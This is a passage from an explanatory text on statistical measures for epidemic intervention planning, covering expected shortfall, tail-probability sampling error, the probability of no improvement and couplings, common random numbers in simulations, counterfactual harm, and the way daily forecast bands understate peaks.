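The bound makes A look six times better than B, while the expected shortfall shows a much smaller advantage. If A's large outbreak had 6,000 cases, A's expected shortfall would be 4,820. The shortfall also changes smoothly with the tail probability, without the bound's jump from 100 to 600.

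Acerbi and Tasche object to quantiles mainly because the quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the separate quantiles. Suppose two towns both use intervention A and their outbreaks are independent. Each town has a 5% bound of 100 cases, but the chance that at least one town has a large outbreak is 1 − 0.96² = 0.078, and the 5% bound for the total is 610. A regional health department that added the two bounds might stock supplies for only 200 cases. The expected shortfall of a total is never more than the sum of the separate expected shortfalls. In this example, the total's is about 695 and the sum is 1,000.

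In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules to capture losses in the tail. Planners can also combine the shortfall with the average. *COVID-19* (2021) does this in a model for distributing ventilators, which minimises expected infections and deaths plus a chosen multiple of the expected shortfall. Choosing the multiple is another value judgement, because it sets how much of an increase in the average a planner would accept to make the worst outcomes less severe.

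The buffered probability of exceedance is the inverse of expected shortfall. Norton and colleagues describe it as roughly the share of worst outcomes whose average equals a given level. At a level of 500, it is 0.05 for A and about 0.12 for B, slightly higher than their threshold probabilities of 0.04 and 0.10. Unlike a threshold probability, it rises if the large outbreaks become larger. But it's harder to explain to a city council, and like expected shortfall, it depends on the far end of the distribution, where forecasts are least reliable.

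### Setting the critical level and the tail probability

The critical level should correspond to something that fails when the count passes it. For example, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, helped Austin, Texas, choose when to tighten and relax restrictions. Austin's hospitals estimated that they had 1,500 beds for COVID-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care. Intensive care would probably fill up first, so the researchers used 331 as the limit. They looked for the least costly policy that had at least a 95% chance of keeping the number of intensive-care patients within that limit for a year.

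The policy they chose exceeded the limit in 2.7% of test simulations. In October 2020, the hospitals cut their estimate to 200 beds because of staffing problems and a rise in other patients. The median peak under the policy had been 255 patients, so at least half of the simulations would have exceeded the new limit. The researchers recalculated the policy and recommended tightening restrictions earlier. That winter, the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200.

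Changing the critical level therefore had a far larger effect than any plausible change in the 5% tolerance. It makes sense to calculate the threshold probability for several critical levels, particularly when capacity depends on staff as well as beds.

The critical level is also different from the level at which a city should act, because the city needs to act before its beds are full. *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation* notes that authorities often choose action levels arbitrarily. In its simulations of Chicago, a seven-day delay raised the probability of exceeding capacity by 10–60%, and stronger measures afterwards could not make up for the delay.

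One way to choose a tail probability is to decide how often an excess would be tolerable. *Modelling the Extremes of Seasonal Viruses and Hospital Congestion* (2020), a study of flu in a Swiss hospital, estimates the number of positive cases that the hospital would exceed on one day in seven. That number was 18 when the minimum temperature was −10°C and 11 at 0°C. A hospital might accept one crowded day a week, but a city can't accept running out of intensive care beds that often.

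In their vaccination study, Boudreau and colleagues use a critical level of 500 cumulative cases and a tail probability of 1 in 10,000, which is 500 times smaller than Austin's tolerance. A probability this small might suit an outbreak that could overwhelm a whole country. But a town that used it to decide how many nurses to hire would be preparing for something that happens in one outbreak out of 10,000, and the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

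### Robust decision making

Boudreau and colleagues present the worst-case bound as a way to select policies with the "best worst-case scenario", and link it to robust decision making. Lempert and Popper developed that method with the computer scientist Steve Bankes at RAND, a US research organisation, from the early 1990s. It is for problems without a reliable forecast. People propose a strategy, and a computer searches a wide range of possible futures for those in which the strategy does badly. They then revise the strategy and repeat the search. The aim is a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives whichever future occurs.

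A worst-case bound from a single model is not robust in this sense, because it requires the model's probabilities to be right. In the example, A's bound of 100 depends on the probability of 600 cases being no higher than 0.05. If the model's probability is 0.04 but the true probability is 0.06, this small error removes A's whole advantage, because its real bound is 600, the same as B's.

The threshold probability is less sensitive to forecast error here. A remains less likely than B to reach 500 cases unless its true probability of a large outbreak exceeds 0.10, two and a half times the forecast. To make the comparison more robust, a planner could recalculate each statistic under several models, with different transmission rates or contact patterns, and see which conditions change the preferred intervention.

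### Sampling error in the tail

The sampling error of a simulated ensemble matters most in the tail, where the useful measure is the relative error: the standard error divided by the probability itself. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) gives the formula for a single run, and for $R$ independent runs it becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pR}}.$$

The number of runs needed for a given relative error is therefore roughly proportional to $1/p$. The table shows what this means for an ensemble of 75,000 runs, the number Boudreau and colleagues used to check each vaccination strategy.

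| Tail probability | Expected runs in the tail | Relative error | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,750 | 1.6% | 1,900 |
| 0.01 | 750 | 3.6% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 75 | 12% | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 7.5 | 37% | 999,900 |

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, an ensemble of 75,000 simulations has only seven or eight runs in the tail. There could easily be as few as 3 or as many as 13 by chance, so the true bound could lie anywhere between the 3rd and the 14th largest run. An intervention that halved the probability would reduce the expected number of tail runs from 7.5 to 3.75, a difference about as large as its standard error.

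The simulations therefore can't precisely check the bound that Boudreau and colleagues calculate. The 75,000 runs also share 150 networks, so they are not fully independent, and the real error may be larger than 37%. The calculation overestimates high counts by generation 10, so a bound this far into the tail is one of its less reliable results.

Austin's ensemble was much smaller, with 300 runs for each policy. That was adequate for a tolerance of 5%, but not for finer comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested a policy that protected hospital beds in general and another based on France's alert levels. The hospital-bed policy had a 20% chance of exceeding intensive care capacity, and the French one had a 38% chance. This gap is about five times its standard error, if the runs are independent. To measure the size of the shortage, they counted the patient-days above capacity. The 95th percentile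 was 1,476 for the hospital-bed policy and 1,273 for the French one, which reverses the ranking. The 99th percentiles were 2,388 and 2,948, which reverses it again. Either reversal could be due to chance, because each policy had only 15 runs above the 95th percentile and three above the 99th.

Expected shortfall needs at least as many runs as the bound, because it averages the same few extreme outcomes and a single huge outbreak can change it considerably. Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2023), in *Analytic solution of Markovian epidemics without re-infections on heterogeneous networks*, write that simulation is especially difficult near the threshold between shrinking and growing outbreaks, where they say most real epidemics occur. Importance sampling can help, but according to *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007), a poorly chosen scheme can be much worse than ordinary simulation. With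 only a few hundred runs, a bound at 5% is easier to justify than one at 1 in 10,000.

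## How likely is it that an intervention shows no improvement?

The probability of no improvement is the chance that an epidemic with the intervention is at least as bad as one without it. Boudreau and colleagues include this measure because random differences between epidemics can easily hide an intervention's effect when that effect is small.

They define it as

$$\mathcal{P}^g_{worse} = \sum_{s=1}^{\infty} \bar{\psi}^g_s\,\chi^g_s, \qquad \chi^g_s = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \psi^g_i.$$

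Here $\bar{\psi}^g_s$ is the probability of exactly $s$ cumulative cases by generation $g$ with the intervention, and $\chi^g_s$ is the probability of $s$ or fewer cases without it. Multiplying the two probabilities treats the epidemics as independent, as if one were drawn at random from each forecast. Since "$s$ or fewer" includes $s$, a tie counts as no improvement.

In the example with outbreaks of 10, 100 or 600 cases, the baseline probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so $\chi$ is 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Intervention A has probabilities of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.04, which gives

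$$0.50 \times 0.5 + 0.46 \times 0.8 + 0.04 \times 1 = 0.658.$$

Intervention B, which gives 10 cases with probability 0.90 and 600 with probability 0.10, has a 0.55 probability of showing no improvement. An intervention with no effect would have the same distribution as the baseline, so its probability of showing no improvement would be 0.69.

| Compared with an independent baseline outbreak | Fewer cases | Same | More cases | No improvement |
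|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | 0.342 | 0.396 | 0.262 | 0.658 |
| Intervention B | 0.450 | 0.470 | 0.080 | 0.550 |
| No effect | 0.310 | 0.380 | 0.310 | 0.690 |

### Reading the number

The value for an intervention with no effect follows from symmetry. If two independent outbreaks come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the larger one. Let $t$ be the probability of a tie. Each outbreak is then larger with probability $(1-t)/2$, and adding the ties gives

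$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

In the example, $t$ is 0.38 and the result is 0.69. A probability of no improvement above 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that an intervention is more likely to hurt than to help. A's probability of 0.658 is below 0.69, so A is slightly better than doing nothing.

The lowest possible value in this example is 0.5, because half of the baseline outbreaks stop at 10 cases and would tie with an intervention that held every outbreak to 10. The useful range therefore runs from 0.5 to 0.69, the value for no effect, and B is much closer to 0.5 than A is. In a forecast with hundreds of possible counts, ties are rarer and the value for no effect is closer to 0.5. Outbreaks that die out immediately keep it higher. If 30% of outbreaks end with the first case, those alone produce ties with probability 0.09.

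Counting each tie as half removes the problem. *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (2019) uses this version, in which an intervention with no effect always scores 0.5. A would score 0.46 and B 0.315. Mann and Whitney introduced the unadjusted quantity in 1947 to measure how far two distributions overlap, according to *Rank-Based Procedures in Factorial Designs* (2016).

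Neither version accounts for the size of a difference. Intervention A cuts the chance of 600 cases from 0.20 to 0.04, yet it scores almost the same as an intervention that does nothing, because reducing an outbreak from 600 cases to 100 changes few of the pairwise comparisons.

### Why two forecasts are not enough

Boudreau and colleagues' formula compares two unrelated epidemics, although they describe the statistic as a comparison with "a realization of the same epidemic in the same population" without the intervention. To compare an epidemic with itself, a modeller also needs a coupling, which is a rule for matching outcomes under the intervention to outcomes without it, because the two marginal distributions do not determine how outcomes are matched.

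Suppose the baseline gives 0 or 100 cases, each with probability 0.5, and the intervention gives 0 cases with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4. Three couplings fit these forecasts equally well.

| Coupling | Fewer cases | Same | More cases | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Matched | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

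With opposite coupling, the intervention prevents every large outbreak that would have happened and causes others that would not have happened. With matched coupling, it prevents one large outbreak in five and causes none. The matched case, which most people would find more believable for a vaccine, has the highest probability of no improvement because the intervention makes no difference 90% of the time. A planner who wants to know about harm should therefore look at the probability of more cases, which excludes ties.

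The gap between the "fewer" and "more" columns is 0.1 in every row because the outcome has only two levels. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023) show in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* that the gap in this case equals the difference between the two forecasts' probabilities, whatever the coupling. The coupling can affect the gap when an outcome has three or more levels.

### Hand's paradox

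The independent comparison can even point in the wrong direction. Imagine three equally likely kinds of epidemic.

| Kind of epidemic | Cases without the intervention | Cases with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 |

The intervention makes two of the three epidemics worse, so the probability that it fails to improve an epidemic chosen at random is two-thirds. But if we draw one epidemic at random from each column, the one with the intervention has fewer cases in six of the nine possible pairs, so the formula gives a probability of no improvement of one-third.

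Hand's paradox, named after a 1992 paper by the statistician David Hand, is that a treatment can look better when different people are compared even though it makes most individuals worse off. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla explain in *High Confidence Inference on the Probability an Individual Benefits from Treatment* (2022) that even a perfect randomised trial can't resolve the paradox, because nobody can be in the treatment group and the control group at once. Matching similar people does not help enough either. *Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026) warns that the paradox can arise even in studies of identical twins. Trial statisticians often settle for comparing different people, as *Who's Winning?* (2026) does, because a trial can estimate the probability that a randomly chosen treated person does better than a randomly chosen untreated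 one.

Planners sometimes want to compare separate epidemics, such as when they ask whether a town that vaccinates this year will have fewer cases than a similar town that did not. Assuming that the two epidemics are independent may then be fair. But this is the wrong comparison for judging whether vaccination made the town's own epidemic less severe.

### What the forecasts do settle

The two distributions do limit the answer. Let $S_1$ be the number of cases with the intervention and $S_0$ the number without. The version of the limits that Gabriel and colleagues give for outcomes with ties can be written as

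$$\max_j\big[P(S_1 \ge j) - P(S_0 > j)\big] \;\le\; P(S_1 \ge S_0) \;\le\; 1 - \max_j\big[P(S_0 \ge j) - P(S_1 \ge j)\big].$$

These are called Makarov bounds, after a result from 1982. For the upper bound, if the probability of 100 or more cases is 0.5 without the intervention and 0.4 with it, then the intervention must bring at least 10% of epidemics below 100 cases. Those epidemics improve, so the probability of no improvement is at most 0.9. The lower bound comes from making as many epidemics improve as the two distributions allow. In the example with 0 or 100 cases, the opposite coupling reaches the lower bound of 0.5, and the matched coupling reaches the upper bound of 0.9.

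In the example with three outcomes, the probability of no improvement is between 0.5 and 0.84 for A, between 0.5 and 0.6 for B, and between 0.5 and 1 for an intervention with no effect. So B would leave at most 60% of outbreaks no better. The bounds on the probability of strictly more cases are more informative. They are 0 to 0.5 for A and 0 to 0.1 for B, so we can conclude from the forecasts alone that B rarely makes an outbreak worse, but we can't conclude this about A.

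Using the version for ties is important when the outcome is a count. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives the more common formula, which doesn't adjust for ties. In the example with 0 or 100 cases, that formula would give a range of 0 to 0.9 for the probability of no improvement.

Extra information about each epidemic can narrow the range. Yan and colleagues show that calculating the bounds within groups and then averaging them never makes them wider. Suppose half of all towns are crowded, and the intervention lowers their chance of 100 cases from 0.9 to 0.75. In the other towns, it lowers the chance from 0.1 to 0.05. The overall probabilities are still 0.5 and 0.4, but the bounds are now 0.75 to 0.85 in crowded towns and 0.90 to 0.95 elsewhere, for an average of 0.825 to 0.90. Knowing which towns are crowded rules out most of the strange couplings,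 in which vaccination prevents large outbreaks in some towns but causes them in others.

### Coupling two simulations

A simulation can also supply a coupling, because the modeller can run the same simulated town twice. One way to do this is with common random numbers, where each chance event gets the same random draw in both runs.

In the two-generation outbreak, each case infects two people with probability 0.5, and an intervention lowers that probability to 0.25 from generation 1 onwards. Suppose each case has a random number between 0 and 1. A case in generation 1 infects two people if its number is below 0.5 without the intervention, or below 0.25 with it. If each case has the same number in both scenarios, the intervention can remove infections but never add any.

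| What the two outbreaks share | No improvement | More cases with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| The first case's draw | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Every case's draw | 0.78 | 0 |

All three rows have the same forecasts for each scenario. The formula of Boudreau and colleagues assumes that the two scenarios share nothing. This produces a 29% chance that the outbreak is larger with the intervention, although the intervention can't cause any infections in this model. Part of that 29% comes from pairing outbreaks that had already diverged before the intervention began. Sharing the first case's draw removes this part, because the half of outbreaks that end with the first case then do so in both scenarios.

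### Why the same seed fails

A computer gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Modellers usually try to create common random numbers by starting both runs from the same seed. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* that this works only if both runs use each number in the sequence for the same event.

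In one of their examples, two people who can't infect each other each face some risk of infection. The program draws a random number for person 1, who catches the disease if the number is below their risk. If person 1 is infected, the program draws another number for the incubation period before moving on to person 2. Suppose each person's risk is 0.4, a vaccine lowers person 1's risk to 0.12, and the sequence begins 0.30, 0.10, 0.80. Without the vaccine, person 1 catches the disease, the incubation period uses 0.10, and person 2 gets 0.80 and stays healthy. With the vaccine, person 1 stays healthy, so person 2 gets 0.10 and falls ill. Person 2's result changed only because the program skipped the incubation draw, but comparing the two runs makes it look as if vaccinating person 1 infected person 2.

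A placebo causes the same problem. If the program draws a random number to check whether a useless vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number, and the epidemic may take another course. Each run is still a valid sample from its scenario, so forecasts for each scenario and averages over many runs remain correct. The errors affect comparisons between paired runs, including estimates of the probability of no improvement.

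Some modellers use separate sequences of random numbers for different types of event, such as births and infections. An extra birth then doesn't change the numbers used for infections, but an extra infection still shifts the numbers used for later infections.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend event-keyed draws instead. Each event gets an identifier, such as "infection, person 2, day 14", and the program calculates its random number directly from the seed and the identifier:

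$$U_e = g(\text{seed}, \text{event}_e).$$

The number no longer depends on what happened earlier in the run. If person 1 stays healthy, the program never generates the incubation number. This requires a counter-based generator, which can produce any number in a sequence without first producing the others. Buffalo and colleagues cite speed tests of two such generators. Threefry was about 5% faster than a standard generator, and Philox took about twice as long as the standard one.

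The identifier for a person's infection number should include the date. Otherwise the person would get the same number every day, which would amount to fixed lifetime susceptibility. The identifier should not include the current number of cases, because the intervention changes it. Newborns shouldn't receive the next free number as their identifier, since a vaccine that saves a parent may add a birth and renumber everybody born later. Building each newborn's identifier from the parent's identifier and the birth order avoids this.

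### What counts as the same event

The modeller has to decide which events are the same in both scenarios, because a program can't. Suppose an infectious nurse is on duty at a patient's clinic appointment. Under the intervention, an equally infectious colleague replaces that nurse, so the patient's risk is 0.4 in both scenarios. The modeller could attach the random draw to the appointment or to the pair of patient and staff member.

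If the draw belongs to the appointment, the patient has the same outcome in both scenarios, and the probability of no improvement is 1. If it belongs to the pair, the scenarios use different draws, so the patient does better under the intervention with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, worse with probability 0.24, and the same otherwise. The probability of no improvement is then 0.76. The infection risk is 0.4 in every case, so we could not tell from infection data which key is right.

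Buffalo and colleagues treat the choice of key as a substantive assumption. Keying by appointment assumes that the model already includes everything relevant about the two nurses. Keying by pair allows for unknown differences between them, but then a comparison between nurses has a clear meaning only as an average over many patients, not for this particular patient. If the identifiers are so specific that the scenarios share no events, the draws are independent again.

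### How much common random numbers help

In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein and colleagues tested an earlier way of aligning random draws, which gives each type of decision its own random sequence and each simulated person a fixed place in that sequence. They compared it with the usual single sequence, using matching seeds for both methods. The two methods gave indistinguishable forecasts for each scenario, as they should, but differed in how much the gap between scenarios varied from one pair of runs to the next.

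For a given number of runs, the variance of an estimated difference is proportional to

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_1) + \mathrm{Var}(S_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(S_1, S_0).$$

The more closely the outcomes of paired runs vary together, the larger their covariance and the fewer runs the modeller needs. If both scenarios have the same variance and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, pairing reduces the required number of runs to $1-\rho$ times the number needed with independent runs.

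The first study simulated severe bleeding after childbirth in a population of 100,000, with 250 runs for each scenario. A prevention package that was 60% effective reached either 10% or 90% of mothers. The package reduced maternal deaths in every pair of runs with aligned draws. With the usual method, random differences between runs hid much of the effect, especially at 10% coverage. Aligned draws needed 38 times fewer runs to measure the effect on maternal deaths at 10% coverage, but only 3 times fewer at 90%.

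The second study added transmission. It simulated giving a vaccine with 70% efficacy to part of a population of 10 to 10,000 people with fixed contacts. Aligning the draws reduced the number of runs needed more than tenfold when 5% of people were vaccinated, but by only about 20% when 90% were. A small intervention leaves most of the epidemic unchanged, so the runs with and without it stay highly correlated. This correlation weakens as the intervention changes more of the epidemic.

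The third study concerned male circumcision, which lowers men's risk of catching HIV by about 60%. Klein and colleagues simulated stopping a circumcision programme in 2020 or continuing it until 2025, in a population that began with 10,000 people, and ran each scenario 500 times. The usual method produced a substantial number of paired runs with more infections when the programme continued than when it stopped, while aligned draws produced very few. Those few are not necessarily errors, because a man who avoids HIV may live longer, catch it later and pass it on to somebody who would otherwise have escaped it.

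| Years after the decision | Reduction in runs needed for infections averted | Reduction in runs needed for deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24-fold | 95-fold |
| 20 | 2.3-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 50 | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold |

The advantage fades because the programme eventually affects almost everybody in the simulation, through partners, births and deaths. If the usual runs were uncorrelated, a 24-fold saving would correspond to a correlation of about 0.96 and a 1.4-fold saving to about 0.29. After 50 years, two versions of the same epidemic have little in common, so even carefully coupled runs will give a probability of no improvement closer to that from independent runs.

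### The dispute over counterfactual harm

Suppose a modeller has a coupling and finds that the intervention makes 5% of epidemics worse. Statisticians disagree about whether that number should affect the decision. They say an action causes "counterfactual harm" when it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it.

The case for counting harm to individuals starts from the medical principle of doing no harm. An average can hide such harm, since a large benefit to a few people can outweigh small losses to many. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) cites an example in which a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but is safe only for women. Some researchers therefore propose giving more weight to a death that a treatment causes than to one it fails to prevent.

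Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimising harm can produce a circular ranking of options. They invent three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form, which is worse than latent tuberculosis but better than the extensively drug-resistant form.

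Whatever the coupling, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the switch would help at least as many patients as it harmed could therefore go from nothing to strong antibiotics to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. This happens because the comparison counts avoiding death and avoiding nausea equally, which is also why it hid A's advantage.

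Sawant and Stensrud would instead give each outcome a value and choose the treatment with the highest average. This always produces a consistent ranking of treatments, but it depends on the values. Strong antibiotics have the highest average on one of their scales, while giving no treatment does on another that puts the six outcomes in the same order.

Independent comparisons of interventions can be circular too. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives an example that also works with case counts. Intervention A leads to 2, 4 or 9 cases, B to 1, 6 or 8, and C to 3, 5 or 7, with each count equally likely. All three average 5 cases. B has fewer cases than A, C has fewer than B, and A has fewer than C, each with probability 5/9. A planner who compares every intervention with the same baseline avoids this, because each intervention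 gets a single number by which to rank it.

Koch and colleagues reply that caring about harm isn't inconsistent. In their framework, a person ranks complete situations, including what every available option would have led to. Choosing between two interventions is then a different situation from choosing between one of them and a third, so the pairwise choices don't contradict one another. If a planner compares all three interventions together and scores each by the expected number of others it beats, they tie and the ranking is no longer circular. With this method, the ranking of two options can depend on which others are on the list. That may be tolerable for one decision, but it would be awkward for an agency that adds new vaccines to its comparison every year.

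Gelman and Mikhaeil raise another objection, using Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. Suppose a player gives half as much credit for being saved by the safer gun as for being saved by the more dangerous one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that the safer gun would spare the player and the other would kill is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The probability of the reverse is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Halving 6/42 gives 3/42, which is less than 5/42, so under this weighting the player should pick the gun that is more likely to kill.

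Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense in other settings. For example, cash bail could stand in for the safer gun, release without bail for the other gun, and a new arrest for death. A judge might reasonably be more troubled by an arrest that bail caused than by one that it failed to prevent. In their view, the roulette example shows only that those weights don't suit roulette.

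This is a fair defence of the weights, but the calculation also depends on the coupling. The figure of 5/42 comes from assuming independence. With matched coupling, bail would cause no new arrests and would prevent one for every 42 defendants, so the same judge should impose it. The choice of coupling reverses the decision, but we can't tell from court records which coupling is true, because they only show how many people are arrested with and without bail.

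Koch and Imai prove that the average of a counterfactual loss can be calculated from the options' separate distributions, without knowing the coupling, only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one option's outcome. A penalty for doing worse than the alternative depends on two outcomes at once, so it isn't such a sum. When there are only two options, any loss that is such a sum ranks them the same way as some ordinary loss that ignores what might have happened. A health department deciding whether to use a single intervention can therefore either rely on a coupling that it can't check against data or use a criterion that needs no counterfactuals.

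With three or more options, a decision-maker can consider whether a milder measure would have worked. Koch and Imai describe a judge who regrets detaining somebody if a milder measure would have prevented a crime. A health department choosing between a lockdown, masks and no action could likewise add a penalty for imposing a lockdown when masks would have been enough. To calculate the average penalty, it would need only the probability that masks are enough.

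## Why can daily uncertainty bands not answer questions about peaks and crossings?

A forecast that gives a separate distribution for each date does not specify how the values on different dates are related. Most questions about an epidemic's peak, or about it crossing a given level at some point, depend on that relationship. Similarly, two separate forecasts, one with an intervention and one without, do not specify how the two outcomes would be related in the same epidemic.

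Take five equally likely trajectories of the number of patients who need a bed in a hospital with 100 beds.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 60 | 120 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Trajectory B | 30 | 60 | 120 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Trajectory C | 20 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 70 | 30 |
| Trajectory D | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 70 |
| Trajectory E | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
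| *25th percentile* | 20 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| *Median* | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| *75th percentile* | 40 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 40 |

A chart of the last three rows would show a median that peaks at 60 patients and a band that never goes above 70. Yet patients outnumber beds in four of the five trajectories, in different weeks, so the chance of a bed shortage is at most 20% in any one week but 80% over the six weeks.

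### Transmithaca and Denmark

*Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented island, Transmithaca, whose million inhabitants know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive. Their epidemiologists simulate the same epidemic with different start dates and plot percentiles of the number infected on each date. The islanders use this chart to prepare for 2,000 to 3,000 infections at the peak, but every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000.

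The percentiles are correct for each date. On any given day, most simulated epidemics are either still growing or already past their peak, so few exceed 4,000 that day, even though all of them do at some point.

Juul and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts they had helped make for Denmark. One ensemble contained 500 curves of daily hospital admissions from May to October 2020 and assumed the worst case, in which Danes stopped social distancing. In 67% of the curves, the peak was above the ensemble's 75th percentile for that day. The share was 54% in an ensemble with moderate assumptions about distancing and 38% in one with best-case assumptions.

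If the curves never crossed, each would keep the same rank throughout, and exactly 25% of the peaks would lie above the 75th percentile. The excess comes from curves that change rank. The Danish percentiles can still be correct, but it is a mistake to read the top of the band as a limit on the peak, because a curve's peak is its value on its highest day, not on a day picked at random.

### What separate dates leave open

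Suppose that admissions have a 0.1 chance of exceeding some level on Monday and the same chance on Tuesday.

| Link between the days | Above the level on both days | Above it on at least one day |
|---|---|---|
| Both high or neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Never both high | 0 | 0.2 |

All three rows fit the two daily forecasts equally well. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that, for any two or more dates with continuous marginal distributions, there are different joint distributions that share those marginals but give different probabilities for events that depend on the path. Their proof uses Sklar's theorem, which splits a joint distribution into its marginals and a copula. The copula describes only how the dates are linked, and the marginals do not determine it.

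If $p_k$ is the probability of being above the level on date $k$, the marginals guarantee only that

$$\max_k p_k \;\le\; P(\text{above on at least one date}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_k p_k\Big).$$

For 30 days with a probability of 0.1 each, the range is 0.1 to 1.

Forecasters sometimes assume that days are independent, which would give a 0.96 chance of at least one high day in the 30 days. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that this assumption usually underestimates persistence, because high days tend to follow high days. With a 0.1 chance each day, the probability of four high days in a row is 0.0001 if the days are independent and 0.1 if they are perfectly linked. When high days cluster, assuming independence also overstates the chance of any high day.

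In the hospital example, assuming independence instead underestimates the risk. The chance of a shortage is 0.2 in each of weeks 2 to 5, so independence would give $1 - 0.8^4 = 0.59$ for at least one shortage, but the true figure is 0.8. This happens when a forecaster expects one short wave but doesn't know its date, because a peak in one week then rules out a peak in another. Independence is therefore not a safe default, and we can't tell from the daily distributions whether it makes the estimate too high or too low.

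A forecaster can also take the link between dates from another source. In ensemble copula coupling, for example, the forecaster samples values for each date and arranges them in the same rank order as the trajectories of a reference ensemble. The result inherits any bias in the reference, which is a particular concern if the reference does not include the intervention and the intervention changes how long outbreaks last.

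### Cumulative counts and hospital beds

Cumulative counts avoid the problem because they never fall. The total is at or above a critical level in generation 8 exactly when it reached that level in generation 8 or earlier. The threshold probability that Boudreau and colleagues calculate for each generation is therefore also the probability that the crossing has happened by then. Subtracting the previous generation's value gives the probability that it happens in that generation. The maximum of a cumulative count is its final value, so the distribution on the last date is also the distribution of the maximum.

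Counts that can fall lack this property. In the two-generation outbreak without an intervention, the probability of at least two infectious people is 0.5 in generation 1 and 0.375 in generation 2. The probability of at least two in either generation is 0.5, because nobody can be infected in generation 2 unless somebody was infected in generation 1. Treating the generations as independent would give 0.69.

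Hospital occupancy falls as patients leave, but Boudreau and colleagues' threshold probability uses cumulative cases, which never fall. Suppose 600 patients each need a bed for one week in a hospital with 100 beds. If they arrive evenly over three weeks, about 200 need a bed at once. If they arrive evenly over ten weeks, about 60 do. An intervention that spread arrivals out in this way would prevent the shortage, but the cumulative total would pass 500 by the end of the epidemic either way, so the probability of passing 500 by then would be the same with or without the intervention.

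Applying the critical level to the new cases in each generation, $m_g$, would come closer to measuring the strain on hospitals, though the strain also depends on how many cases need admission and how long those patients stay. *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series* already tracks most of the counts needed for this. It uses one set of variables for the people currently in each stage of the disease and another for those who have just entered it, and resets the second set to zero at every time step. Its flu model includes a hospital stage, so the first set could track the number of occupied beds.

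Calculating the chance of a bed shortage at some point in the winter requires the joint distribution of occupied beds across dates, not just a separate distribution for each date.

### First-passage time, peak size and time above a level

With trajectories, a planner can calculate a number for each whole path and then look at how that number varies across the ensemble. If $y_k$ is the outcome on date $k$ of a forecast covering $h$ dates, and $C$ is the level of interest, three useful summaries are

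$$\tau = \min\{k : y_k > C\}, \qquad P = \max_k y_k, \qquad E = \sum_{k=1}^{h} \mathbf{1}\{y_k > C\}.$$

The first-passage time $\tau$ is the first date on which the outcome is above the level, $P$ is the peak size, and $E$ is the number of dates above the level. *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* also uses the peak value as one of its features for describing an epidemic.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
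|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week above 100 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | None by week 6 |
| Peak size | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Weeks above 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Trajectory E has no first-passage time within the forecast. Statisticians call it censored because we know only that any crossing comes after week 6. Leaving out censored trajectories can make a good intervention look harmful. Suppose an intervention prevents the shortages in C and D. The average first-passage time among the trajectories that still have one falls from 3.5 weeks to 2.5, so the intervention appears to bring shortages forward.

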